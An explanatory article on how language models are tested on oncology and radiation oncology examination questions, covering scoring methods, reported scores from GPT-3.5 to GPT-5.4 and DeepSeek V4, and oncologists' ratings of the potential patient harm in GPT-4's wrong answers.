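# Language models on oncology examination questions and the clinical errors that high scores hide

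## What are oncology examination questions, and how are language models tested on them?

Oncology examination questions are multiple-choice questions on the diagnosis and treatment of cancer. Professional societies and certifying boards write them to train and assess cancer doctors. Since 2023, researchers have also used them to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The questions are convenient for this because they are hard, specialists have already settled the answers, and marking takes seconds. The best models now answer most of them correctly, so it matters what a correct answer consists of and what kind of examination it comes from.

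A language model is a computer program that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, and then adjust to respond usefully to questions. It learns a good deal of medicine in the process. Longwell, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Large Language Models on Medical Oncology Examination Questions*, tested eight models on 147 questions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, performed best. Only one of the eight had special training in biomedicine.

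### The question sets

Medical oncologists treat cancer with drugs and radiation oncologists treat it with radiation. Each specialty has its own examinations.

In medical oncology, the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) publishes the Oncology Self-Assessment Series, free practice questions that anyone can read on its website, with answers and explanations. Oncologists write the questions to fit the topic outline of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies US medical oncologists (ASCO, 2021). ABIM draws up the outline by asking practising specialists how often they meet each topic and how important it is, then checking their replies against the conditions that oncologists see in Medicare patients. Longwell and colleagues used 52 questions from the free series. ASCO also sells a much larger question bank as part of its Self-Evaluation Program (ASCO-SEP). The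 bank held more than 1,000 questions when ASCO (2023) advertised it to doctors preparing for certification. *Evaluating advanced artificial intelligence in oncology education and clinical knowledge assessment*, by Ahmed, Ibrahim and Khayal, used 832 questions from this bank.

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) holds an annual examination of 100 questions. Of these, 75 are single-choice (type A), and 25 give four statements that the candidate must each mark correct or incorrect (type K'). Longwell and colleagues used ESMO's trial questions, which are samples posted to familiarize candidates with the format, rather than the examination itself. They took the 80 type A questions from 2021 and 2022 and excluded five that depended on images. Some type A questions ask for the one wrong statement, which is easy to miss because only a negation in bold signals it.

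Much of the work in radiation oncology uses the 2021 in-training examination (TXIT) of the American College of Radiology (ACR). Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, take the TXIT every year. The 2021 exam has 300 questions, including some on physics, statistics and radiation biology, and is freely available on the College's website. Huang, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) gave it to two OpenAI models in *Benchmarking ChatGPT-4 on a radiation oncology in-training exam*. Dinç, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used it again in *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* to compare a newer model with the old ones on the same questions.

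*Evaluating the capability of large language models in radiotherapy* (Kadoya, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of questions from the Japanese board examinations for medical physicists, radiologists and radiation oncologists. *Benchmarking large language models* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,053 questions from an officially recommended exercise book for a Chinese national qualification in radiotherapy technology, which technologists and physicists take.

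Hardly any of these examinations give a doctor a licence to practise. The ESMO examination "has no legal standing", in ESMO's words, because only national authorities can license doctors. It forms the written part of board certification in Switzerland and Slovenia, and elsewhere it certifies knowledge by ESMO's own criteria. ASCO's *General Information* calls its in-training examination low-stakes and tells trainees not to study for it. ACR does not intend TXIT scores to decide promotions or eligibility for the boards. The Japanese examinations do lead to certification, which is a board's statement that someone meets the standard of the specialty. But a headline about a chatbot passing its oncology boards will often be describing a practice test.

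### One question, worked through

Oncology examination questions usually open with a vignette, a short written description of a patient. In one question, which ASCO (2022) published and Longwell and colleagues reprinted with GPT-4's reply, a 62-year-old woman is having palliative chemotherapy for breast cancer that has spread to her lung and bones. She comes to the clinic with sudden shortness of breath and a dry cough. She made a six-hour car journey two days earlier. Her legs are more swollen than usual, and the right side of her back hurts when she breathes in deeply. A scan shows a pulmonary embolus, a blood clot lodged in the lung.

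The candidate then has to choose the most appropriate treatment from four:

- A: heparin, injected under the skin
- B: warfarin, an older anticoagulant tablet
- C: low molecular weight heparin, followed by warfarin
- D: low molecular weight heparin or a direct oral anticoagulant, a newer kind of tablet

All four options are anticoagulants, so the candidate has to know that cancer changes the choice among them. ASCO counts only D as correct, reasoning that large late-stage trials support both drugs in that option for clots caused by cancer, and that low molecular weight heparin is preferable to warfarin. GPT-4 chose D and gave much the same reasons.

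This question leaves out much of the clinical work. The scan has already established the diagnosis. The test-taker doesn't have to set a dose, choose between the two kinds of drug that option D groups together, or ask about previous bleeding or kidney function, which the vignette doesn't mention.

The answer marked correct is usually based on a trial or a guideline, meaning a professional body's published recommendations for care. The US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), for example, issues guidelines for most cancers. When guidelines change, the marked answer to an old question may no longer be correct.

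### How researchers run the test

Researchers first remove unsuitable questions. Huang and colleagues dropped seven TXIT items that couldn't be answered without an image, which left 293. Kadoya and colleagues also removed questions whose answers were no longer correct under later guidelines, and others that their reviewers thought inappropriate or ambiguous.

Testers then choose the prompt, the text that the model receives. Longwell and colleagues pasted each question and its options into the ChatGPT website. Zhu and colleagues also told the model that it was a radiotherapy technician sitting the examination and that it should return the letter without explanation. The review *Large language model use in clinical oncology* describes a team that tried five framings on the same kind of question, including one that asked the model to answer like a resident preparing for the boards. Careful testers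 also open a new session for every question, because earlier replies in a conversation influence later ones. Huang and colleagues at first started a new chat only after every five questions, and later repeated the whole examination with one question per conversation.

The tester then has to extract a letter from the model's reply, which is not always straightforward. GPT-4 answered in paragraphs, and for 33 of the 147 questions Longwell and colleagues had to ask again before it chose an option. Dinç and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for replies that ended with "Final answer" and a letter. Zhu and colleagues marked a missing answer or an extra letter as wrong.

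Scoring means comparing that letter with the answer key, the list of answers the examiners count as correct. A match normally earns one point and anything else earns none. One TXIT question turned out to have two correct answers, and Huang and colleagues gave each model half a point for naming one of them. The Japanese boards publish no answers, so experienced physicists and radiation oncologists wrote a key for Kadoya and colleagues. Accuracy on those exams therefore measures agreement with these specialists.

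The better studies also run the test more than once. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Dinç and colleagues ran the TXIT five times on GPT-5 and got totals within a percentage point of each other. Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models*, spread five rounds of 335 radiation and cancer biology questions over three months. Longwell and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 a second attempt at the 22 questions it had missed, and it got 12 of them right. Retrying only the missed questions can raise a score but not lower it, so the first-attempt score is the one to use.

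### When there is no key

A model produces an explanation along with the letter of its chosen answer. Longwell and colleagues had two oncologists also grade the explanations on a four-step scale, from right with no errors to wrong with major errors. The oncologists judged how much harm the wrong answers could do, and for most of them the potential harm was not trivial.

A real patient's case may have no single correct answer. Researchers then often compare the model's recommendation with the decision of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a treatment recommendation for a cancer patient. In one case that Dinç and colleagues collected, the board recommended that an 83-year-old woman with advanced rectal cancer receive the non-surgical treatment before any operation. Agreement between a model's recommendation and such a reference decision is called concordance.

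Human graders disagree with one another, and the usual measure of how far they agree is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. If two doctors each approve half of a set of answers, they would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. The two oncologists who graded GPT-4's explanations reached 0.83 on a weighted version, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Four radiation oncologists who rated the correctness of GPT-5's treatment plans for Dinç and colleagues reached only 0.083, on a version for more than two raters. A figure that low calls for some caution, because when nearly every plan gets a good mark, chance agreement is already high and a few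 differences of opinion are enough to bring kappa close to zero.

### What the percentage means

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. GPT-4 answered 125 of the 147 questions correctly, an accuracy of 85.0%.

Blind guessing earns an average score of 25% on questions with four options and 20% on questions with five. Longwell and colleagues mixed the two formats, so a guesser could expect about 33 correct answers, or 22%. Partial knowledge raises the score further, because a candidate who doesn't know any of the answers but can rule out two wrong options on every four-option question will get about half of them right by guessing between the other two.

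Any set of 147 questions is also only a sample of those that an examiner might have written, and another set would have given a somewhat different score. The 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A common approximation, with p for accuracy and n for the number of questions, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 125 correct answers out of 147, the 95% confidence interval is 85.0% plus or minus 5.8 points, or roughly 79% to 91%. Longwell and colleagues report 78.2% to 90.4%, which is slightly lopsided, like the intervals that more exact methods give for scores near the top of the scale. If researchers drew many such sets of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the whole pool.

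Scores are much less precise when a test has few questions. Longwell and colleagues wrote 20 new questions because the published ones might have been in the models' training data, a problem called contamination. GPT-4 got 17 right, which is 85.0% again, but the confidence interval runs from 62.1% to 96.8%. GPT-4 may therefore do as well on unseen questions as on published ones, or a good deal worse. With the 1,053 questions that Zhu and colleagues used, the margin is at most about three points either way. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were selected, so errors in the answer key or leaked questions can shift a score by any amount without widening the interval.

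### Comparing a model with human candidates

Doctors' scores on the same test are usually unavailable. The most quoted human figures come from ESMO's 2022 examination. Krings's *Report on the ESMO Examination 2022 in Medical Oncology* gives an average score of 60.7% for the 532 candidates, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so roughly two-thirds of them scored between 49% and 73%. The pass mark was 53.2%, and 77.4% of candidates passed.

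Longwell and colleagues compared those figures with GPT-4's results and judged the models comparable with trainees. But the candidates and the model took different exams. GPT-4 answered single-choice trial questions, and ESMO publishes the answers to its trial questions. The candidates sat an unseen exam in which a quarter of the questions were true-or-false. GPT-4 clearly did well, but we can't tell from these figures how many points ahead of a trainee it was.

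A pass mark is also a poor measure of general competence. ESMO's examiners set theirs at 53.2% after the examination, once they had removed six questions and reviewed how difficult the rest had proved. They adjust the mark from year to year to keep the standard constant. In 2024 it was 56.2%, and the best of that year's 688 candidates scored 91.7%, according to ESMO. Average scores also depend on who takes the examination. In 2022 they ranged from 51.6% in Cairo to 75.3% among the eight candidates in Athens. Britain's national examination for the specialty had a pass mark of 61.9% in 2025, according to The Federation's *Specialty Certificate Examination (SCE) in Medical Oncology 2025*, but that doesn't show whether it is harder or easier than ESMO's.

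Even less information is available on how people score on the American question sets. ASCO releases no summary scores for its self-assessment series, so Longwell and colleagues reported the results of one co-author, who took ASCO's in-training examination in 2019, scored between 35% and 88% depending on the topic, and still ranked at the 91st percentile. Huang and colleagues compared their models with a "standard pass rate" of 60% on the TXIT, but the TXIT ranks residents against each other and has no pass mark. A better comparison, though an old one, is Paulino's *Results and Resident Evaluation* (2008), which reports that the 572 residents who took the 2007 exam answered an average of 60.7% of questions correctly.

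## How well do language models score on oncology examinations?

The best models now score above 90% on several oncology examinations, whereas the free version of ChatGPT scored 56% in early 2023. But the improvement has been uneven. GPT-5 scored 92.8% on an American examination and 75.4% on a Japanese one in the same year, and the later GPT-5.4 answered only two-thirds of a Chinese question set correctly.

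### Early scores in medical oncology

In *Assessment of ChatGPT-3.5's Knowledge in Oncology*, Odabashian, Bastin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, 1,040 questions from the ASCO-SEP bank in February and March 2023. It answered 583 correctly, or 56.1%. A doctor needs 70% on the same bank to claim credit for continuing education. GPT-3.5 had one attempt at each question and got no marks for naming two options, even if one was right. That happened 37 times, so more lenient marking could have raised the score by at most three or four percentage points.

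GPT-3.5's scores by topic ranged from 48.8% on cancers of the digestive system (102 of 209 questions) to 80% on the development of new drugs (8 of 10). The lower score is more reliable because it is based on many more questions. Odabashian and colleagues point out that the model's training text ended in 2021, while cancer treatment changes quickly. They also think that ASCO's questions are harder for a model than general licensing questions, because they often require choosing which treatment to give first and which to keep for when the first one fails.

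Ahmed and colleagues tested two newer products on their 832 ASCO-SEP questions and published the results in June 2025. Gemini Advanced, then Google's paid chatbot, scored 74.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 60%, only four points more than GPT-3.5 had scored two years before. The two teams used different selections from the bank, so the difference doesn't measure progress between the models. Still, 60% is a poor result for a model released a year after GPT-4.

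Two teams have tested language models on the Turkish Society of Medical Oncology's annual board examination. In *The Performance of ChatGPT and Google Bard in Medical Oncology Board Examination*, Şahin, Dinçer and colleagues (2026) used 290 questions from 2021 to 2023. GPT-4 scored 59.3%, GPT-3.5 42.8% and Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, 36.2%. All three did better when the team translated the questions into English, and better on general knowledge than on patient cases. Although the article is recent, the models date from 2023.

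In *Benchmarking LLM chatbots' oncological knowledge*, Erdat and Kavak (2025) tested models in Turkish on 790 questions from eight of these examinations, held between 2016 and 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 77.6% and passed all eight. GPT-4o averaged 67.8% and passed seven. Meta's Llama-3 passed four and Google's Gemini 1.5 passed three, and both averaged less than 50%. Models from the same period can evidently score very differently, as *Comparative Evaluation of LLMs in Clinical Oncology* also reports for five earlier models on 2,044 questions. Scores were lower on the recent Turkish examinations, especially the 2024 one. Erdat and Kavak suspect outdated training data, although a harder examination would also lower scores.

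### Three generations on one examination

TXIT scores are easier to compare because researchers at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany have given the same 2021 exam to three successive OpenAI models. In August 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five times each, and the models averaged 62.1% and 78.8%. In 2025, Dinç and colleagues tested GPT-5, which scored 92.8%. GPT-3.5's score was close to the average of the residents who took the 2007 exam, though that exam had different questions.

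These figures slightly understate the gain, because GPT-5's total includes the seven image questions that Huang and colleagues had dropped. It got two of them right, about what guessing among four options would produce. Without those seven, its score would have been about 94%. Seven questions are too few to measure how well a model reads medical images, but they account for five of GPT-5's roughly 22 errors, and the older models' scores don't cover image reading at all.

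Dinç and colleagues attribute the improvement to genuine advances in the model, but some of it could come from memorization of the exam questions and answers. The exam was on the ACR's website by 2023, and Huang and colleagues posted a set of answers online that year, two years before OpenAI released GPT-5.

GPT-5's accuracy on the exam varied by subject. It got at least 95% right in physics, statistics, biology and tumours of the nervous system and eye, and about 90% on digestive and urological cancers, but only 75.0% in gynaecology. When Dinç and colleagues sorted the questions by clinical task, GPT-5 got 47 of 49 right on the choice of treatment, 88.9% on brachytherapy (placing a radiation source inside or beside the tumour) and 87.5% on dose. GPT-4 had been weak in the same areas. In its first run, on the ChatGPT website in April 2023, it scored 41% in gynaecology and 57% on dose, and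 got one of six brachytherapy questions right.

Dose questions usually require knowing a particular number. GPT-4 missed one about how much radiation to give after surgeons have removed a nerve-sheath tumour from the arm but left microscopic cancer behind. GPT-5 still got one in eight dose questions wrong. The total score counts each of these errors the same as an error in statistics, although a wrong dose is more likely to injure a patient.

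Missing knowledge explains some of the errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both replied that they knew PORTEC-3, a trial that added chemotherapy to radiotherapy for cancer of the womb, but both then gave the wrong answer about which tumour type had benefited most. When Huang and colleagues pasted the trial's abstract into the conversation, both answered correctly. Dinç and colleagues think GPT-5's remaining gaps have a similar cause, because much brachytherapy guidance is in specialist documents and many trial protocols are behind paywalls.

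A model with a higher total score can also do worse on some questions. On the website run, GPT-4 corrected 57 of GPT-3.5's errors but got 25 questions wrong that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Part of that is chance, but GPT-4 also scored 45% on lymphoma and leukaemia, lower than GPT-3.5, so doctors treating those cancers had no reason to expect better answers from the upgrade.

### How much the product version matters

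Companies often sell several versions of a model under nearly the same name. GPT-5 Pro, for example, is a more expensive version of GPT-5 that uses more computation for each answer. Between July and October 2025, Kadoya and colleagues tested both on 236 questions from the 2020 to 2023 Japanese board examinations for radiation oncologists. GPT-5 scored 75.4% and GPT-5 Pro scored 90.3%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came between them at 79.0%. xAI's Grok 4 scored 63.9%, and its more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, scored 70.4%. On the Japanese examination for radiologists, however, the ordinary Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 Heavy, 79.9% to 78.7%. All five products did worse on the radiation oncologists' examination than on those for radiologists and medical physicists. GPT-5 scored 86.1% on the radiologists' examination and 88.0% on the medical physicists'.

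GPT-5's score also varied by year, from 66.7% on the 2020 exam to 82.8% on the 2021 exam. After exclusions, these exams had only 51 and 58 questions, so chance could account for much of the difference.

It is harder to say why GPT-5 did so much worse in Japan than on the TXIT. The questions were different and in Japanese, and Kadoya and colleagues pasted in a batch of them at once, while Dinç and colleagues opened a new session for each question. Dinç and colleagues also barred web search, which makes the gap more puzzling because Kadoya and colleagues suggest that good search was one reason the ChatGPT products did well.

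Similar Japanese words probably caused at least one error. On a question from the radiologists' examination, all five products accepted the statement that holding the breath after breathing out protects the heart during radiotherapy to the left breast. Patients should hold it after breathing in. The Japanese words for breathing in and breathing out differ by a single character, and Kadoya and colleagues think the models confused them.

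### The newest models tested

Nobody appears to have published oncology examination scores for models released in the second half of 2026. Publication in this field is slow. For example, a May 2026 article by Bertschmann and colleagues covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, which were all available in 2023.

The newest models with a score are GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, released in March and April 2026. In May, Zhu and colleagues tested them on the 1,053 questions from the Chinese exercise book. GPT-5.4 scored 66.1%. DeepSeek V4, made by a Chinese company, scored 98.4% in its fast setting and 99.8% in its expert setting.

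In January 2026, Mohammed, Kruschel and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and a paid version of Gemini on 70 questions written by another team (*Benchmark-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT and Gemini in Radiation Oncology*, 2026). GPT-5.2 got 66 right (94.3%) and Gemini 68 (97.1%). With so few errors, mistakes in the answer key matter more, and Mohammed and colleagues found the key wrong or doubtful on three questions.

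Two of the three questions concern the same patient, whose vulvar cancer has spread to one lymph node. On one, both models put the cancer in stage III, as current rules require, and lost the mark because the key lists a lower stage. The other asks for a more detailed classification, and the key puts the node in the wrong size category. GPT-5.2 chose the right category and lost the mark, while Gemini's answer matched the key and gained one. The third question is about a trial in which more patients survived with chemotherapy and radiotherapy than with chemotherapy alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The key lists this as a proven advantage. Neither model did, so both lost the mark. If a marker accepts the models' reading of the trial and corrects the key on the other two questions, Gemini loses its lead and both models score 69 out of 70.

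The closest evidence for models from the second half of 2026 comes from medical physics. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models in October on calculations from radiotherapy, imaging, nuclear medicine and radiation protection. The answers are numbers with units, so a model can't guess from a list of options. A program generates the problems from a secret key, so no model can have seen them before. GPT-6 Astra solved all 300 problems it received. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 99.3% and 99.7% of 600.

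The problems don't involve choosing a patient's treatment, so they aren't an oncology examination, but the results are a clear example of how a good score can hide a repeated error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 93.7% of the problems, but on one common task, calculating how much radiation a machine must deliver for a treatment field, it left out the same correction for distance in 19 of 20 cases. The omission raises the result by 3.0% to 6.5%, so a physicist who relied on the model for this task would have got too high a figure nearly every time.

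### Why scores from different question sets can't be ranked

The table lists the main examination results by model generation.

| Model | Tested | Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Feb–Mar 2023 | ASCO-SEP | 1,040 | 56.1% | Odabashian and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | Aug 2023 | TXIT 2021 | 293 | 62.1% | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | published 2026 | Turkish board, 2021–2023 | 290 | 42.8% | Şahin and colleagues |
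| GPT-4 | Aug 2023 | TXIT 2021 | 293 | 78.8% | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | published 2026 | Turkish board, 2021–2023 | 290 | 59.3% | Şahin and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | published 2025 | ASCO-SEP | 832 | 60% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Gemini Advanced | published 2025 | ASCO-SEP | 832 | 74.8% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | published 2025 | Turkish board, 2016–2024 | 790 | 67.8% | Erdat and Kavak |
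| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | published 2025 | Turkish board, 2016–2024 | 790 | 77.6% | Erdat and Kavak |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | TXIT 2021 | 300 | 92.8% | Dinç and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Jul–Oct 2025 | Japanese radiation oncologist board | 236 | 75.4% | Kadoya and colleagues |
| GPT-5 Pro | Jul–Oct 2025 | Japanese radiation oncologist board | 236 | 90.3% | Kadoya and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Jan 2026 | Radiation oncology questions | 70 | 94.3% | Mohammed and colleagues |
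| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | Chinese exercise book | 1,053 | 66.1% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4, expert setting | May 2026 | Chinese exercise book | 1,053 | 99.8% | Zhu and colleagues |

Accuracy scores from different examinations do not give a sensible ranking of the models. GPT-4 scored 85.0% on the 147 questions that Longwell and colleagues used, which is higher than GPT-5 scored in Japan and far higher than GPT-5.4 scored in China. But on the TXIT, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 faced the same text questions, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher. GPT-4's own scores range from 59.3% to 85.0% depending on who set the questions, a wider spread than the gap between the two models on the TXIT.

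*Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, a 2026 review, warns against comparing scores across specialist examinations because the examinations differ in purpose, specialty, candidates and marking. It reports that GPT-4 scored 73.5% on a Chinese critical care examination and 58% on a Chinese ultrasound examination.

Scores also depend on researchers' choices. GPT-4 got 74.1% on the TXIT when Huang and colleagues used the ChatGPT website in April 2023, and 78.8% when they sent it the same 293 questions through OpenAI's programming interface in August. That difference of nearly five points is as large as the gap between many rival models. Kadoya and colleagues excluded 34 of 270 questions from the radiation oncologists' exam papers, some of which were outdated. A model that followed current guidelines would have lost marks on the outdated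 questions if they had been kept.

Comparisons between two models are most reliable when one team gives both the same questions under the same conditions, but even then the result may not hold on another test. Gemini Advanced scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o on the ASCO-SEP questions, whereas Gemini 1.5 scored at least 17 points lower than GPT-4o on the Turkish examinations. Google used the Gemini name for several models, so Gemini Advanced and Gemini 1.5 may not have been the same model.

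Zhu and colleagues ran a more direct check in August 2026 by translating their 1,053 questions into English and retesting the same models. DeepSeek's expert setting fell from 99.8% to 76.9%, and its lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 34 points to 15. GPT-4o scored nine points below GPT-5.4 in Chinese but one point above it in English.

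## What did oncologists find when they rated the wrong answers for harm?

GPT-4 answered 22 of 147 questions incorrectly in the study by Longwell and colleagues, which *JAMA Network Open* published in June 2024. Oncologists judged that 18 of the wrong answers had a medium or high likelihood of causing moderate to severe harm if someone acted on them. Those 18 were 81.8% of GPT-4's errors but 12.2% of all its answers, so the model looks much more dangerous by the first measure than by the second.

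### How the team rated the answers

The team, mostly based at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre and the University of Toronto, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on its questions between May and October 2023. The other six models were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 got 125 questions right, GPT-3.5 got 89, and Mixtral, the best of the open-weight models, got 87. BioMistral, the biomedical model, got only 50. GPT-4 missed ten of the 52 ASCO questions, nine of the 75 ESMO questions and three of the 20 that the team's own oncologists had written.

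The two oncologists who graded GPT-4's explanations took their disagreements to a third. They rated an error as major if the explanation showed a limited grasp of the ideas behind the question, and minor if GPT-4 seemed to understand the ideas but still answered incorrectly. Of the 22 wrong answers, nine had major errors and 13 had minor ones.

The oncologists also rated how likely each wrong answer was to harm a patient and, on a separate scale, how severe that harm would be.

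| Likelihood of harm | Extent of harm | Wrong answers | Share of errors | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Mild | 4 | 18.2% | 2.7% |
| Medium | Moderate | 14 | 63.6% | 9.5% |
| High | Severe or fatal | 4 | 18.2% | 2.7% |

"Minor" here describes how well GPT-4 understood the subject, not the danger to the patient. A model can understand a topic well and still recommend something that injures people. Only nine answers had major errors, so at least half of the 18 answers rated medium or high for harm must have had minor ones.

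The ratings for likelihood and severity of harm also matched in every case, which is odd because the two often differ in medicine. A drug may cause mild nausea in nearly everyone and a fatal reaction in one patient in ten thousand. The match suggests that the oncologists formed a single impression of how serious each error was, and that the second scale added little information.

### Why GPT-4 got these questions wrong

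The oncologists traced 14 of GPT-4's 22 errors to wrong or missing knowledge alone, three to faulty reasoning alone, and three to both. In the other two, GPT-4 had misread the question, and one of those answers also contained a knowledge error.

The oncologists found no hallucinations, which they defined as content that nobody can verify or that conflicts with the facts. An answer with a factual error seems to meet that definition, so they presumably reserved the word for outright inventions, such as a trial that never took place.

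GPT-4 did worse when a question depended on recent research. One of the oncologists dated each question by the newest publication needed to answer it. GPT-4 missed 12 of the 106 questions that needed nothing published after 2017 (11.3%), three of the 20 that depended on work from 2018 or 2019 (15.0%), and seven of the 21 that depended on later work (33.3%). The last group is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14.6% to 57.0%, but the overall trend was statistically significant.

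GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, which can explain why it missed both questions that needed later knowledge. But it also made five errors on research from 2020 and 2021 that was already available by then. Longwell and colleagues suggest that training gives every text the same weight, regardless of age or quality. Articles and web pages about an older treatment have accumulated for years, while there may be only a few about a trial that overturns it. This problem is serious in oncology because US approvals of cancer treatments rose from about seven a year in the early 2000s to 56 a year between late 2017 and 2022.

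Newer training text would not have fixed most of the errors, because 12 of the 22 were on questions that a well-read oncologist could have answered in 2017.

### Cisplatin for a patient with damaged kidneys

One of the four most serious errors was in the answer to an ESMO question about a patient with muscle-invasive bladder cancer, which has grown into the bladder's muscular wall. The patient had arrived with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors had put in nephrostomy tubes, which drain urine from the kidneys through the skin of the back, but the patient's creatinine clearance had recovered to only 38 mL/min. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle, and its clearance is the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of it each minute. *Cisplatin eligibility in the neoadjuvant setting of patients with muscle-invasive bladder cancer* (Pichler, Fritz and colleagues, 2024)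 reports a median clearance of 87 mL/min among 245 patients with this cancer whose clearance was measured directly.

GPT-4 recommended neoadjuvant chemotherapy (chemotherapy before surgery) with cisplatin. In 2023, this was the standard treatment before bladder removal and the right answer for most patients with this diagnosis. Pichler and colleagues cite pooled trials in which it raised five-year survival by 5 to 8 percentage points. But cisplatin is toxic to the kidneys, and doctors usually withhold it when clearance is below 60.

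The limit is somewhat flexible. According to *Revisiting Treatment of Metastatic Urothelial Cancer*, patients whose only problem is a clearance between 40 and 60 may be able to take cisplatin in split doses with extra fluid. *Reevaluating the role of platinum-based chemotherapy in the evolving treatment landscape* reports that most academic centres give the drug to selected patients with a clearance of 50 to 59. The formulas that estimate clearance from a blood test can also underestimate it. Pichler and colleagues found that at least 78% of patients with an estimate between 40 and 59 had a clearance of 60 or more when doctors measured it from a 24-hour urine collection. A clearance of 38 is below all of these ranges. An oncologist might have ordered a urine collection to be sure, but the number in the question did not justify starting cisplatin.

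This error would be easy to overlook, because the advice is correct for the diagnosis and wrong only for this patient.

Treatment has since changed. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two other drugs, enfortumab vedotin and pembrolizumab, used together before and after surgery for patients who can't have cisplatin (Society for Immunotherapy of Cancer, SITC, 2025). In July 2026 the FDA extended the approval to everyone with this cancer who is a candidate for bladder removal, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves Pembrolizumab or Pembrolizumab and Berahyaluronidase Alfa-pmph*. The evidence came from a trial of 808 patients, in which 87% of those on the new combination were alive after two years, compared with 81% of those on cisplatin-based chemotherapy. Azari, Salmasi and Stewart (2026), in *Perioperative enfortumab vedotin plus pembrolizumab in muscle-invasive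 bladder cancer*, call the combination a new standard whether or not a patient can take cisplatin. A model that recommended the new drugs to every such patient would now avoid GPT-4's error even if it ignored the kidney result, so the question is now a much weaker test of safety.

### Giving up a treatment that still worked

Another error concerned a 61-year-old woman with colon cancer that had spread to her liver and lungs. Four months of FOLFOX (fluorouracil, leucovorin and oxaliplatin) had shrunk the tumours. She was also taking bevacizumab, an antibody that hinders the growth of blood vessels into a tumour. Then fatigue stopped her from hiking, and tingling from nerve damage, which oxaliplatin commonly causes, stopped her from gardening and cooking. Her tumour had a mutation called *BRAF* V600E, which makes the cancer more aggressive but which certain drugs can target.

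The question asked for the next step:

- A: continue FOLFOX and bevacizumab
- B: switch to capecitabine and bevacizumab
- C: switch to encorafenib and cetuximab, the targeted drugs
- D: switch to a different combination, with irinotecan in place of oxaliplatin, plus bevacizumab

Longwell and colleagues say that she should have stayed on the same treatment without oxaliplatin. Option B amounts to that, because capecitabine is a tablet that the body converts into fluorouracil. GPT-4 chose C. Its reply correctly attributed the nerve damage to oxaliplatin and mentioned capecitabine as an alternative, but recommended encorafenib and cetuximab, noting that they improve survival in patients with the mutation.

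Those facts are more or less right. Encorafenib blocks the mutated BRAF protein, and cetuximab blocks EGFR, a second growth signal that becomes active again when a drug blocks BRAF alone. *Real-World Evidence as a Driver of Precision Oncology and Personalized Therapeutic Sequencing* reports that median survival in the trial that established the pair was 9.3 months, against 5.9 months in the control group. But that trial enrolled patients who had already been treated, and this woman's first treatment was still controlling her cancer. The oncologists therefore classed the answer as an error of reasoning. They gave it a medium likelihood of moderate harm, since the switch might treat her cancer less well but would not put her life in immediate danger.

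Later drug approvals don't make GPT-4's answer, option C, correct, because it leaves out chemotherapy. In 2024, the year after the test, the FDA gave accelerated approval to encorafenib with cetuximab and chemotherapy for colorectal cancers that have spread and carry this mutation, and it granted full approval in February 2026, according to FDA (2026). In the trial behind the decision, patients who had all of these drugs as their first treatment went a median of 12.8 months before the cancer grew or they died, compared with 7.1 months on standard treatment, according to the *Report from the 27th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference*. The trial also tested the two targeted drugs alone, but the investigators stopped that arm after 158 patients. A woman with this tumour might now receive the targeted drugs alongside chemotherapy from the beginning.

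### A rectal cancer question with two defensible answers

The oncologists had some sympathy with a third GPT-4 answer that was marked wrong. The patient had a rectal tumour 15 cm from the anal verge (the outer edge of the anus), at about the top of the rectum. Its stage was cT3N1. The "c" means that doctors judged the stage from examination and scans, "T3" that the tumour had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, and "N1" that it had reached a few nearby lymph nodes.

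GPT-4 recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy before surgery, while ESMO's answer was to operate first and give further treatment afterwards. Longwell and colleagues attributed the disagreement to a fast-moving literature and regional differences in practice, but they still counted the answer among the 22 errors. Accepting it would have changed the results only slightly, raising GPT-4's accuracy from 85.0% to 85.7% and making the harmful share of its errors either 81% or 86%, depending on how this answer had been rated.

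### 82% of errors, 12% of questions

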